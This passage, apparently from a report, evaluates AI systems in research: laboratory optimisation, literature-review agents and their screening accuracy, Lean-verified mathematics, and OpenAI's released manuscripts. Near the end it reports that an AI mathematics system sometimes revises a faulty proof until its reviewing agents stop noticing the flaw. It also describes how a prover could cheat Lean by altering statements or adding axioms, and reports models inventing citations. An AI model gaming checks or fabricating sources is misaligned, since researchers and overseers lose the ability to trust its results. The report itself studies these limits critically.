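OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a language model for optimisation on a much larger scale. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes their attempt to make proteins more cheaply with the molecular machinery of cells but without living cells. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

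The cost of producing a fluorescent test protein fell to $422 per gram, about 40 per cent below the previous best of $698. People chose the protein and the goal, prepared and loaded the reagents, and supervised improvements to the laboratory procedures. The experiment covered only one protein and one production system, so the same mixtures may not save as much with others.

The result is good evidence that a language model can direct a large search when a laboratory can measure every outcome. It doesn't show that the model searched more efficiently than other methods would have, because the main comparison is with an earlier recipe. A fairer test would give a Bayesian optimiser, or a team of specialists using one, the same number of reactions.

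### When experts guide the search

Shields and colleagues compared chemists with a Bayesian optimiser in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (2021). Fifty expert chemists played a game in which they chose conditions for a real reaction and received the yields from stored laboratory data. The chemists made better choices at first, but the optimiser overtook them on average after about 15 experiments. It also performed more consistently.

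*Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros et al., 2019) compared people, an algorithm, and the two working together at learning which conditions would produce crystals of a large molybdenum compound. Predictions based on the algorithm's experiments were 71.8 per cent accurate, compared with 66.3 per cent for people and 75.6 per cent for the two together. Human guidance therefore added 3.8 percentage points to the algorithm's accuracy, even though people alone did worse than the algorithm. This is direct evidence for collaboration, but it comes from a single chemical system.

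The two studies are also relevant to the theoretical disagreement about tasks that are well defined but slow to test. They suggest that an expert's knowledge is most valuable near the start, and that a system can do well without help once it has enough data. A laboratory that can run only 10 or 20 experiments may spend most of the project in that early stage.

Experts can also step in when a search stalls. Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, has an "AI advisor" that monitors progress. If performance drops, it prompts the researchers to decide whether to change the strategy or the range of recipes. University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* reports that the resulting polymer conducted ions and electrons 150 per cent better than those made with an earlier technique. Measuring how much the researchers' decisions contributed to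 this improvement would require running Polybot on the same problem without their input.

Bad advice can slow a search. Hvarfner and colleagues studied this in *πBO* (2022), which describes a way to add an expert's beliefs to Bayesian optimisation. The expert gives each recipe x a weight π(x), with higher weights for more promising recipes. After n experiments, the algorithm multiplies the recipe's usual score by

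π(x)^(β/n),

where β sets how strongly the advice counts. The exponent shrinks as n grows, so the measurements gradually outweigh the expert's opinion.

Suppose β is 10 and the expert mistakenly gives the best recipe a tenth of the weight of a favoured one. The advice cuts the best recipe's relative score by 90 per cent after ten experiments, but by only about 21 per cent after 100. In simulated tests, Hvarfner and colleagues found that good advice sped up the search, while deliberately misleading advice slowed it at first, but the search recovered.

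Excluding a recipe from the search is riskier than giving it a low weight. If an expert removes the best recipe from the list, the algorithm can never find it, however many experiments it runs. Experts who are unsure should therefore rank the recipes and leave the unlikely ones available.

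## Literature synthesis compared with expert reviews

A study missed in the literature search can't affect a review's conclusion. A weak search can also make an old idea look new, as it did for The AI Scientist. After finding studies, reviewers extract data from them, judge how far to trust each one, and combine the findings. A machine working alone makes different kinds of errors in each of these tasks, and some are much easier for a person to catch than others.

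### How a literature agent answers a question

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, the FutureHouse system that Robin's literature agents build on. A language model first turns a question into keywords and searches for papers. Software then splits the papers into passages, converts each passage into an embedding, and keeps up to 30 passages closest in meaning to the question.

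A language model then reads each passage, summarises what it contributes to the question, and scores its relevance. The scoring filters out passages that share the question's vocabulary but do not help answer it. The model writes an answer from the highest-scoring summaries and cites their sources. If the search finds too little, the agent can change the keywords or follow citations to and from useful papers.

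PaperQA2 answered significantly fewer questions correctly when it had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, or when it skipped the summaries. But when weaker models such as GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries, its answers were worse than with no summaries.

OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2, reviews its draft answers and revises them to improve their accuracy, coverage and citations. The hardest part of checking a draft is comparing each claim with its source, because a real paper on the right subject may still not support the sentence that cites it.

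### Finding one answer

Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about details in biology papers. Each answer appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were working towards a biology-related PhD answered some of the same questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on their results.

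Precision is the share of attempted questions that a person or system answers correctly, and accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The last three rows can be calculated approximately from these two figures.

| | PaperQA2 | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| Accuracy | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Right, out of 100 questions | 66 | 68 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Declined to answer | 22 | 8 |

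The "superhuman" in the paper's title therefore applies only to precision. PaperQA2 answered no more questions correctly than the researchers did, but it gave half as many wrong answers because it declined more often. This helps a supervisor because a declined question shows where a person needs to look. If a researcher answered half of the 22 declined questions correctly, the two together would answer 77 per cent correctly, though nobody tested this combination.

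FutureHouse had used the questions to improve PaperQA2, which could have inflated its score. But its accuracy was about the same on 101 questions that the team wrote after most of the engineering was complete. The more important limitation is that each question needed only one passage, so the test didn't measure whether a system can find most of the studies on a subject.

### Finding every study

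A systematic review tries to find and combine all the studies that meet criteria fixed in advance. In the screening stage, reviewers read the title and abstract of every record the search returns, then the full text of the promising ones. Two measures describe how well they do it:

sensitivity = eligible studies kept / all eligible studies

specificity = ineligible studies discarded / all ineligible studies

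Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced otto-SR, which uses language models for screening and data extraction. The revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a test on 32,357 records from five reviews. otto-SR and graduate-level researchers had almost the same specificity, but otto-SR missed only 3.3 per cent of the eligible studies, compared with 18.3 per cent for the researchers.

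An independent test of two other tools was less encouraging. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) repeated the searches from 25 systematic reviews of health research published by Cochrane. They gave GPT-5 each review's criteria and an example of an included study, and asked it to rank 144,120 abstracts. A team that read only the top 15 per cent would have missed about a fifth of the main publications and a third of the supplementary ones, such as protocols.

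ASReviewLab, a screening program that learns from a reviewer's decisions, did better on ten of the reviews. It found 89 per cent of the included studies within the first 500 abstracts of each review.

The table also includes figures from Elicit, which sells a literature tool. The values for GPT-5 and ASReviewLab are calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that a team stopped reading at the stated point.

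| Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | Developers |
| Graduate-level researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% | otto-SR's developers |
| Elicit, abstracts only | 97% | 93% | Developers |
| Two human reviewers, abstracts only | 98% | 69% | Figures quoted by Elicit |
| GPT-5, top 15% of abstracts | 72% | 85% | Independent researchers |
| ASReviewLab, first 500 abstracts | 89% | At least 94% | Independent researchers |

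These rows cover different reviews, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Whether a tool outperforms people also depends on which human baseline it is compared with. The two baselines here differ by 16 percentage points in sensitivity, and otto-SR's result is well above one and slightly below the other.

The gap between otto-SR and GPT-5 isn't due to a newer model either, because otto-SR screened with the older GPT-4.1. Ranking thousands of abstracts may be harder than deciding whether each meets the criteria, and a different prompt might have helped GPT-5.

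Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to read every abstract. They point out that a reader would have had to go through 96 per cent of GPT-5's ranked list to find all the included studies. That figure depends on the lowest-ranked included study, so one unusual abstract can determine it. But a review that aims to find everything can't ignore that study, because a single study sometimes changes the result.

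Suppose two small trials find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 and 3 points, each with a standard error (SE, the uncertainty due to chance) of 2 points. A larger trial finds no effect, with a standard error of 1. A common method gives more weight to the more precise results:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect in trial i. Each small trial has a weight of 0.25, and the large one has a weight of 1.

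| Trials included | Pooled reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.3 | −0.3 to 2.9 |
| Without the small trial that found 3 points | 1.0 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| Without the large trial | 4.0 | 1.2 to 6.8 |

A screener that misses one of the three trials has a sensitivity of two out of three, whichever trial it misses. Leaving out the small trial hardly changes the result, but leaving out the large one makes an inconclusive result appear to show a benefit.

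When otto-SR repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. It seems to have found studies that people had missed, although some of the additional ones may have appeared after the original reviews. With data that two people had verified, the pooled effect became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

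People can remove irrelevant records that a screening system keeps much more easily than they can find relevant studies it discards. At the specificity in the table, otto-SR would wrongly keep about 3,070 of the 146,276 records from the 12 reviews, and a small team could read those. Any missed studies would be among the other 143,000. If there were four, a random sample of 1,000 discarded records would have about a 3 per cent chance of including one. Following citations from the included studies is more promising, and it helped PaperQA2 find more of the right papers.

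In *The 52.7% Problem*, Pacheco-Torgal (2026) discusses MetaSyn, a benchmark based on 442 expert reviews that deliberately includes studies that look eligible but break the rules. Screening can't recover studies that the search missed, but Pacheco-Torgal reports that 90.9 per cent of the right studies were within reach of the search and that language-model agents were still unreliable at selecting them.

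### Extracting the data

Reviewers next copy the details they need from each study, such as the number of patients and the size of the effect. The otto-SR project checked 4,495 of these data points, from 495 studies, against a corrected reference set. otto-SR got 93.1 per cent right, and the human researchers got 79.7 per cent right.

That still leaves many studies with at least one error. The test covered about nine data points per study. If errors were independent, otto-SR would get all nine right for 53 per cent of the studies and the researchers for 13 per cent. Errors probably cluster in badly reported studies, so the actual shares may be higher. Some errors also do less harm than others, such as a wrong publication year compared with a wrong treatment effect.

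Checking an extracted number is relatively quick if the tool shows the passage it came from, but people still make mistakes with a good tool. *SciDaSynth* describes a system that uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help researchers extract data. Researchers using it worked faster than with the comparison method and were about as accurate, but accuracy was below 90 per cent with both methods, even though the questions were simple.

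A second check is therefore worthwhile for important figures. The otto-SR team had two people verify the data before using them in its new Cochrane analyses, so those results are not evidence that the system can work fully autonomously. The original abstract emphasised that the system had repeated and updated the 12 reviews in two days, and equated this to about 12 years of work. The revised abstract omits that comparison and mentions the human verification.

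### Judging the quality of the evidence

A study can report its numbers accurately and still be misleading. Reviewers therefore assess its risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result. For example, patients who know they are receiving the real drug may report more improvement than those who know they are not.

otto-SR assessed 345 studies with three standard checklists. Its agreement with adjudicated human judgments was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure, Gwet's AC2, can stay high when most studies belong in the same category, even if a system misjudges the unusual ones. No separate group of people did the task for comparison, so these figures can't show whether otto-SR is better or worse than a trained reviewer.

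Judging evidence also means noticing when studies disagree. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to build ContraCrow, which extracts a paper's claims and searches the literature for evidence against each one. In one case, a 2010 study of colorectal cancer linked high levels of the protein LEF1 to longer survival, but a study published the next year linked them to shorter survival.

ContraCrow found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper in 93 biology papers. Experts who saw its evidence and reasoning upheld 70 per cent of the 100 contradictions they examined, which suggests about 1.64 per paper. They upheld the contradictions ContraCrow rated clearest at the same rate as the others, so its ratings did not help decide which ones needed checking.

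Experts were less supportive when they judged claims without seeing ContraCrow's reasoning, agreeing with the system 60 per cent of the time and with one another 76 per cent of the time. This second test included claims that ContraCrow had not flagged, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 70 per cent from the first. But it suggests that ContraCrow's reasoning may have persuaded some of the experts in the first test. If so, the figure of 1.64 that Skarlinski and colleagues treat as a lower limit is too high to be one.

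When two studies really do contradict each other, people still have to decide whether the methods, the patients or later discoveries explain the disagreement, because the contradiction alone doesn't show which study is wrong. For example, an old finding that a protein occurs in only one part of the cell may reflect what researchers could detect at the time. People making this decision should probably read the original passages before the system's explanation.

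### Writing the synthesis

FutureHouse also used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts checked 375 statements from 240 of these articles and the corresponding Wikipedia pages, without knowing which source each statement came from.

| Share of statements | PaperQA2 articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
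| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Sources supported 86 per cent of the cited statements in the PaperQA2 articles, close to the 82 per cent for literature claims in the later audit of Kosmos. The PaperQA2 articles clearly outperformed Wikipedia, but Wikipedia's volunteers are a weaker comparison than specialists writing a review. The test also covered only what the articles included, so an article could score very well and still leave out the most important study of a gene.

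OpenScholar, which searches 45 million scientific papers, has been tested against answers written by experts in the subject. Its developers published their results in *Nature* in February 2026. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026) reports that 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts' 51 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. They preferred GPT-4o's answers to the experts' 32 per cent of the time when it worked alone, and 70 per cent when it used OpenScholar's search and citation methods.

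The last two cases used the same model, so the difference came from the scaffold, the software around it. The choice of scaffold mattered very little in the study of general-purpose agents that Bisht and colleagues cite, but a scaffold that finds relevant papers probably helps more because it supplies facts the model lacks.

The scientists judged answers to individual questions, so their judgments do not show that OpenScholar can replace a full review article. They may also have preferred an answer because it was clearer or more complete, without looking up every source. OpenScholar matched the experts on citation accuracy, which is a separate measure.

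GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78 to 90 per cent of its citations, according to the university. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes the study as giving a range of 78 to 98 per cent for models other than OpenScholar. Even when the cited papers existed, their abstracts mostly did not support the claims. Software can remove references that don't exist, but somebody still has to read the remaining papers to check that they support the claims.

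*Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes a more thorough check. The authors had agents search for papers, summarise them with verbatim quotations, and look for evidence against each section of their manuscript. The agents saved them time in choosing what to read, but they then read every work they cited and judged its content themselves.

### How much time does a supervised review save?

Gaddipati, Keya and colleagues (2025) report in *AISSISTANT* that their system, AIssistant, saved 65.7 per cent of research time while people kept control. The system helps researchers write review and perspective papers in data science. Separate agents suggest research questions, find literature and draft each section, and the user chooses which suggestions to pass to the next agent.

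The figure comes from five experienced users, who took 34 minutes with AIssistant for a task that took 99 minutes by hand. A serious scientific review takes much longer than 99 minutes, so the task must have been much smaller. The comparison also covers only time. Checking 33 references afterwards, at two minutes each, would take 66 minutes and cancel the 65 minutes saved.

In a separate test, two researchers used AIssistant to produce 48 papers and corrected them for coherence, format and citations. The review papers averaged only 2.22 out of 6 overall, and the perspective papers averaged 2.31. Gaddipati and colleagues still found some invented references in the perspective papers and warn that people need to verify the output.

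People guided all 48 papers, so the test can't show how much human guidance improved them. It does show the danger of leaving the final check to another model. Human reviewers gave their best scores to papers written with literature search tools, whereas GPT-5 gave its best scores to perspective papers written without them. Gaddipati and colleagues think GPT-5 could not tell real literature from invented. For catching invented literature, being able to look up the sources matters more than being good at reviewing prose.

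Checking earlier may save some of this work. *HiPaper* (2026) describes a system that lets researchers revise the search and choose the papers before it writes a synthesis. A person can then remove an unsuitable study before it affects several paragraphs. The system also links the synthesis to its evidence. Fourteen PhD students tried it on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and the developers concluded that it supported the students' work well.

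### Who tests the tools

Companies now sell "deep research" tools that search in several rounds and write a long report with citations. Much of the evidence for commercial literature tools comes from their makers. Elicit says that its abstract screening approaches the accuracy of two human reviewers, based on the figures in the screening table. It suggests using the tool alongside two people or as the second reviewer, which is more cautious than claiming full automation.

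In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot test SciWeave, their company's literature tool, on 100 questions from OpenScholar's benchmark. They report that SciWeave invented none of its references, while GPT-5.2 invented 59 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62 per cent. These figures suggest that newer models alone do not solve the problem. But a general-purpose model's result depends heavily on whether it can search, and the company has an interest in making its competitors look bad. An independent group should repeat the test with search switched on for every model.

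otto-SR raises a similar concern. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a guide for health librarians, says that its compiler could not assess the system in July 2025 because the developers had not given outsiders access. The developers' results may well be correct, but other researchers need to try the system on reviews that the developers did not choose.

A Cochrane journal invited the developers of AutoLit, another review tool, to describe it, and published their article in October 2025. They had disclosed that they owned shares in the company, but Retraction Watch's *Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it for conflicts* reports that the journal retracted the article for conflicts of interest a few months later.

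The problem extends beyond individual companies. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), a survey of published evaluations, found that reports of good performance rarely came with safeguards that others could verify.

Cochrane is now organising its own trial. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* sets out a plan to compare AI tools with human-only work on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The researchers will measure accuracy, time and the consequences of errors, and can replace tools that perform badly without restarting the trial. According to slides published by the National Academies, the trial will randomly assign tools within 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews.

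The Cochrane trial will include conventional, partly automated and fully automated versions of the same tasks. It could measure what people add when they supervise a tool, which tests of a tool against people working alone can't do. Cochrane has not yet reported results. The trial leaves out risk-of-bias judgments and the writing of conclusions, so its results would cover only the more routine parts of a review.

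## Research whose results a machine can check

In some fields, a program can check a result quickly, without a specialist reading the sources or a laboratory running a test. Autonomous systems should work best in these fields because checking their results takes less time and effort. Mathematics is the clearest case because proof assistants can check proofs, although they can't show whether a result matters.

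### How a proof checker works

Lean is a proof assistant and programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier proofs. The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so an AI system can keep submitting attempts until one passes.

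A system could try to cheat by altering the statement slightly or adding the conclusion as an axiom. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against both. It starts from a trusted copy of the statement, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It accepts only submissions that prove exactly that statement, use only permitted axioms and pass the kernel's check.

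A harder problem is that the formal statement may not mean what the mathematician intended. For example, subtracting natural numbers in Lean gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. So a − b = 0 is true in Lean when a is 3 and b is 5, although a mathematician would read it to mean that a and b are equal.

Mistakes in translating mathematics into Lean are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's library of open problems written in Lean, contained 3,604 statements in October 2026, and that its contributors had made 511 corrections to statements that did not match the original mathematics. In a smaller test described in the same paper, researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed them. Language models then audited the translations and found mistakes the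 reviewers had missed in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

Models are less reliable when they have to judge on their own whether a Lean statement matches the intended mathematics. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 197 examples from 18 Lean projects, and 110 of the examples were mismatches. The researchers searched for statements that developers had later repaired or withdrawn, so this is not a typical error rate. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83 per cent of the examples correctly, while calling every example a mismatch would score 56 per cent. GPT-6 Astra labelled the examples first, and a person decided the ones it was unsure about, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

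A person who checks the match doesn't have to read the whole proof. Qiu and colleagues cite a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 definitions and results. A tool reduced these to the 14 that determine the theorem's meaning.

### How mathematicians steer Google's system

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a co-scientist system for mathematics built on Google's Gemini models. A mathematician discusses the problem with a coordinating agent and approves the research question and goals. The system then pursues several approaches in parallel, with separate agents to search the literature, write code and look for proofs. The mathematician can redirect the work at any time, and the system asks for help when it gets stuck.

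The system writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean, so other language models have to check them. A report is finished only when every reviewing agent approves it.

Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory. Mathematicians can describe a group by a list of generators and the relations between them. The problem is whether every finite group has a finite description in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The system tried to prove and disprove this at the same time. It produced a proof that one of its own reviewing agents marked as wrong, but Lackenby saw a clever strategy in it and realised how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. He then generalised the result and added examples, and a final automated review found two minor faults.

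A system that discarded rejected proofs would have lost this one. The reviewer's criticism also helped Lackenby by showing him exactly where the gap was. He thought the system worked best for people who already knew the area.

Another user, Gergely Bérczi, gave the system a note with background, known methods and suggestions from his earlier experiments. The system found that one of his conjectures failed in the two smallest cases, corrected the statement and proposed a proof of the new version. People were still checking that proof and another when Zheng and colleagues published their report. These examples are selected successes, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other mathematicians found the system less effective.

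In the benchmark test, by contrast, the system received no human input after each question and had up to 48 hours to return an answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave it the hardest problems in its FrontierMath collection. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent), a record in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, solved 19 per cent.

Better software and more computing power therefore made a large difference without human help. The benchmark counted only final answers, so a correct answer could still come from a faulty argument. It also doesn't measure what a mathematician adds. Testing the system on the same problems with and without a specialist would measure this and connect the score to experiences like Lackenby's.

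### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can solve open problems without help. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, aiming for the most significant and difficult.

Some problems listed as open in the catalogue have already been solved. GPT-5 found published solutions, unknown to Bloom, to ten Erdős problems, and an OpenAI manager wrongly announced in October 2025 that it had solved them itself, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Lean could not have exposed this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

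Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different software. Counting every attempt, it solved five problems at least once.

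| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved two of these problems every time, while all 172 attempts on the problems outside the table failed. Running a system again therefore helps with some problems and not others, at least at these budgets. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Counting only the successful runs would make the solutions look at least 30 times cheaper.

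The test may underestimate how often models can find a proof, because they also had to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra work was proving a known result that the paper could cite.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

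### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, which works out to about one published family for every 11 problems. This ratio is only a rough guide to the success rate, since IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI left out results it did not consider significant enough.

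OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people did very little during the runs. But outsiders can check this for only a few results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found published prompts for just ten. A prompt can contain a useful hint, as Bérczi's note to Google's system did.

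About 42 per cent of the 372 main results, roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. For these, the main question about correctness is whether the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they match for the collection.

Some Lean statements are easier to check against the manuscript than others. The manuscripts include a claim that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch. In another case, the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges and Qiu and colleagues point out. Such an omission strengthens a theorem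 about all objects, because it then covers every dimension, but weakens a theorem that an object exists, because the object need not be two-dimensional.

The other 58 per cent of the main results had no complete Lean proof, so readers have to trust the written argument or check it themselves. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

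On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* credits OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but specialists would need far more than a day to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, though he thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious.

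An error in one manuscript can also spread to others that rely on it. One manuscript claims to settle a famous open question by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, neither of which has been confirmed.

Checking proofs with other language models helps but is much less reliable than checking them with Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted with a human mathematician. An AI checker called OSVerify found a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further reviews by OpenAI's tools found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. The notes also report that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, although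 the main conclusions survived revision.

A correct proof also has to be useful to other mathematicians. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, was more optimistic and searched 38 of the families for techniques that others could reuse, though Xie's judgments of the techniques' novelty are provisional and sometimes mixed. An earlier OpenAI result, from August, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, still called the result creative.

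### Searching for better programs

A search can also be automatic when the result is a number instead of a proof. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, and a scoring function runs and scores each new version. The system keeps promising versions and has the model improve them. The people using AlphaEvolve supply the scoring function, so they decide what counts as an improvement.

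The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a corridor. In one variant, the shape must get around both left and right turns. Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to search for larger shapes and check whether each one fits. Each shape that fits proves that the maximum is at least that large, but proving that no larger shape is possible takes a mathematical argument. Zheng and colleagues demonstrate the AI co-mathematician by using it to look for such an argument.

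The scoring function can also be wrong. Suppose it tests whether the shape fits at 1,000 positions along the corridor. A shape that hits the wall between two of those positions would still pass, and a search that rewards size would tend to find such shapes. Whoever writes the function has to anticipate this, for example by calculating how far the shape can move between positions.

Zheng and colleagues report that mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve also spend considerable effort deciding exactly which problem to pursue, often trying smaller or related problems first. Even an unsuccessful search can help them choose. AlphaEvolve failed to settle the harder cases of Bérczi's problem, but its results suggested a possible formula, which he included in his note to the AI co-mathematician.

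### What people supplied, and what the checks missed

The agents in the Erdős test worked without intervention, but people had prepared the task thoroughly. Bloom picked the problems, and Epoch AI provided the software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Contributors to Formal Conjectures had written 50 of the formal statements, and Epoch AI produced the other 18 with AI, which Bloom then reviewed. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, the agents had to decide what would count as a good answer.

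People usually choose the problem, but the October manuscripts may be an exception. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this.

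People also did some work after the model had found its arguments. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean proofs for the August results. In October, people edited the manuscript on the zeta function to make it easier to read.

The AI co-mathematician provides the clearest example of a system getting around a flawed check. When one of its agents can't repair a faulty argument, it sometimes keeps revising until the reviewing agents no longer notice the fault. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare, but the resulting argument can be hard for people to untangle too. Lean would reject such an argument however convincing it looked.

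Even without any attempt to cheat, a mistranslated statement can lead Lean to accept a proof of the wrong result, and this is more likely to matter in large searches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy to prove, and a system solves all of those but only 3 per cent of the rest. It would produce about 79 valid proofs, 50 of them for the wrong statement. The statements that most need rechecking are therefore those whose proofs pass. That meant reading five statements after the Erdős test, but it means reading more than a hundred after a release like OpenAI's.

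## AI systems at work inside research organisations

Tests such as Epoch AI's use problems prepared in advance, whereas records of everyday use show which tasks researchers choose to hand over to AI and how often they have to step in. The most detailed records come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell AI systems and measured their own staff's work.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, the intern is a co-scientist system. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

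OpenAI grouped its researchers' tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and an AI agent judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

This figure doesn't separate brief clarifications from corrections that kept a task from failing. It also covers only tasks that take up to a working day, while the definition includes longer ones. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so success rates may have risen partly because researchers learned which ones suit an agent.

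By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time is a poor measure of useful work because it includes time agents spend repeating failed approaches. The type of work is more informative. In January, the agents' output was mainly code for research and infrastructure. By August, they also gave much more technical help and monitored more training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. As with the Virtual Lab, the amount of text is a poor guide to who made the important choices, but the small share of planning is consistent with OpenAI's account that people set the priorities.

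Researchers seem to have handed much of their troubleshooting over to AI systems. They posted fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions.

### Work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models carry out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

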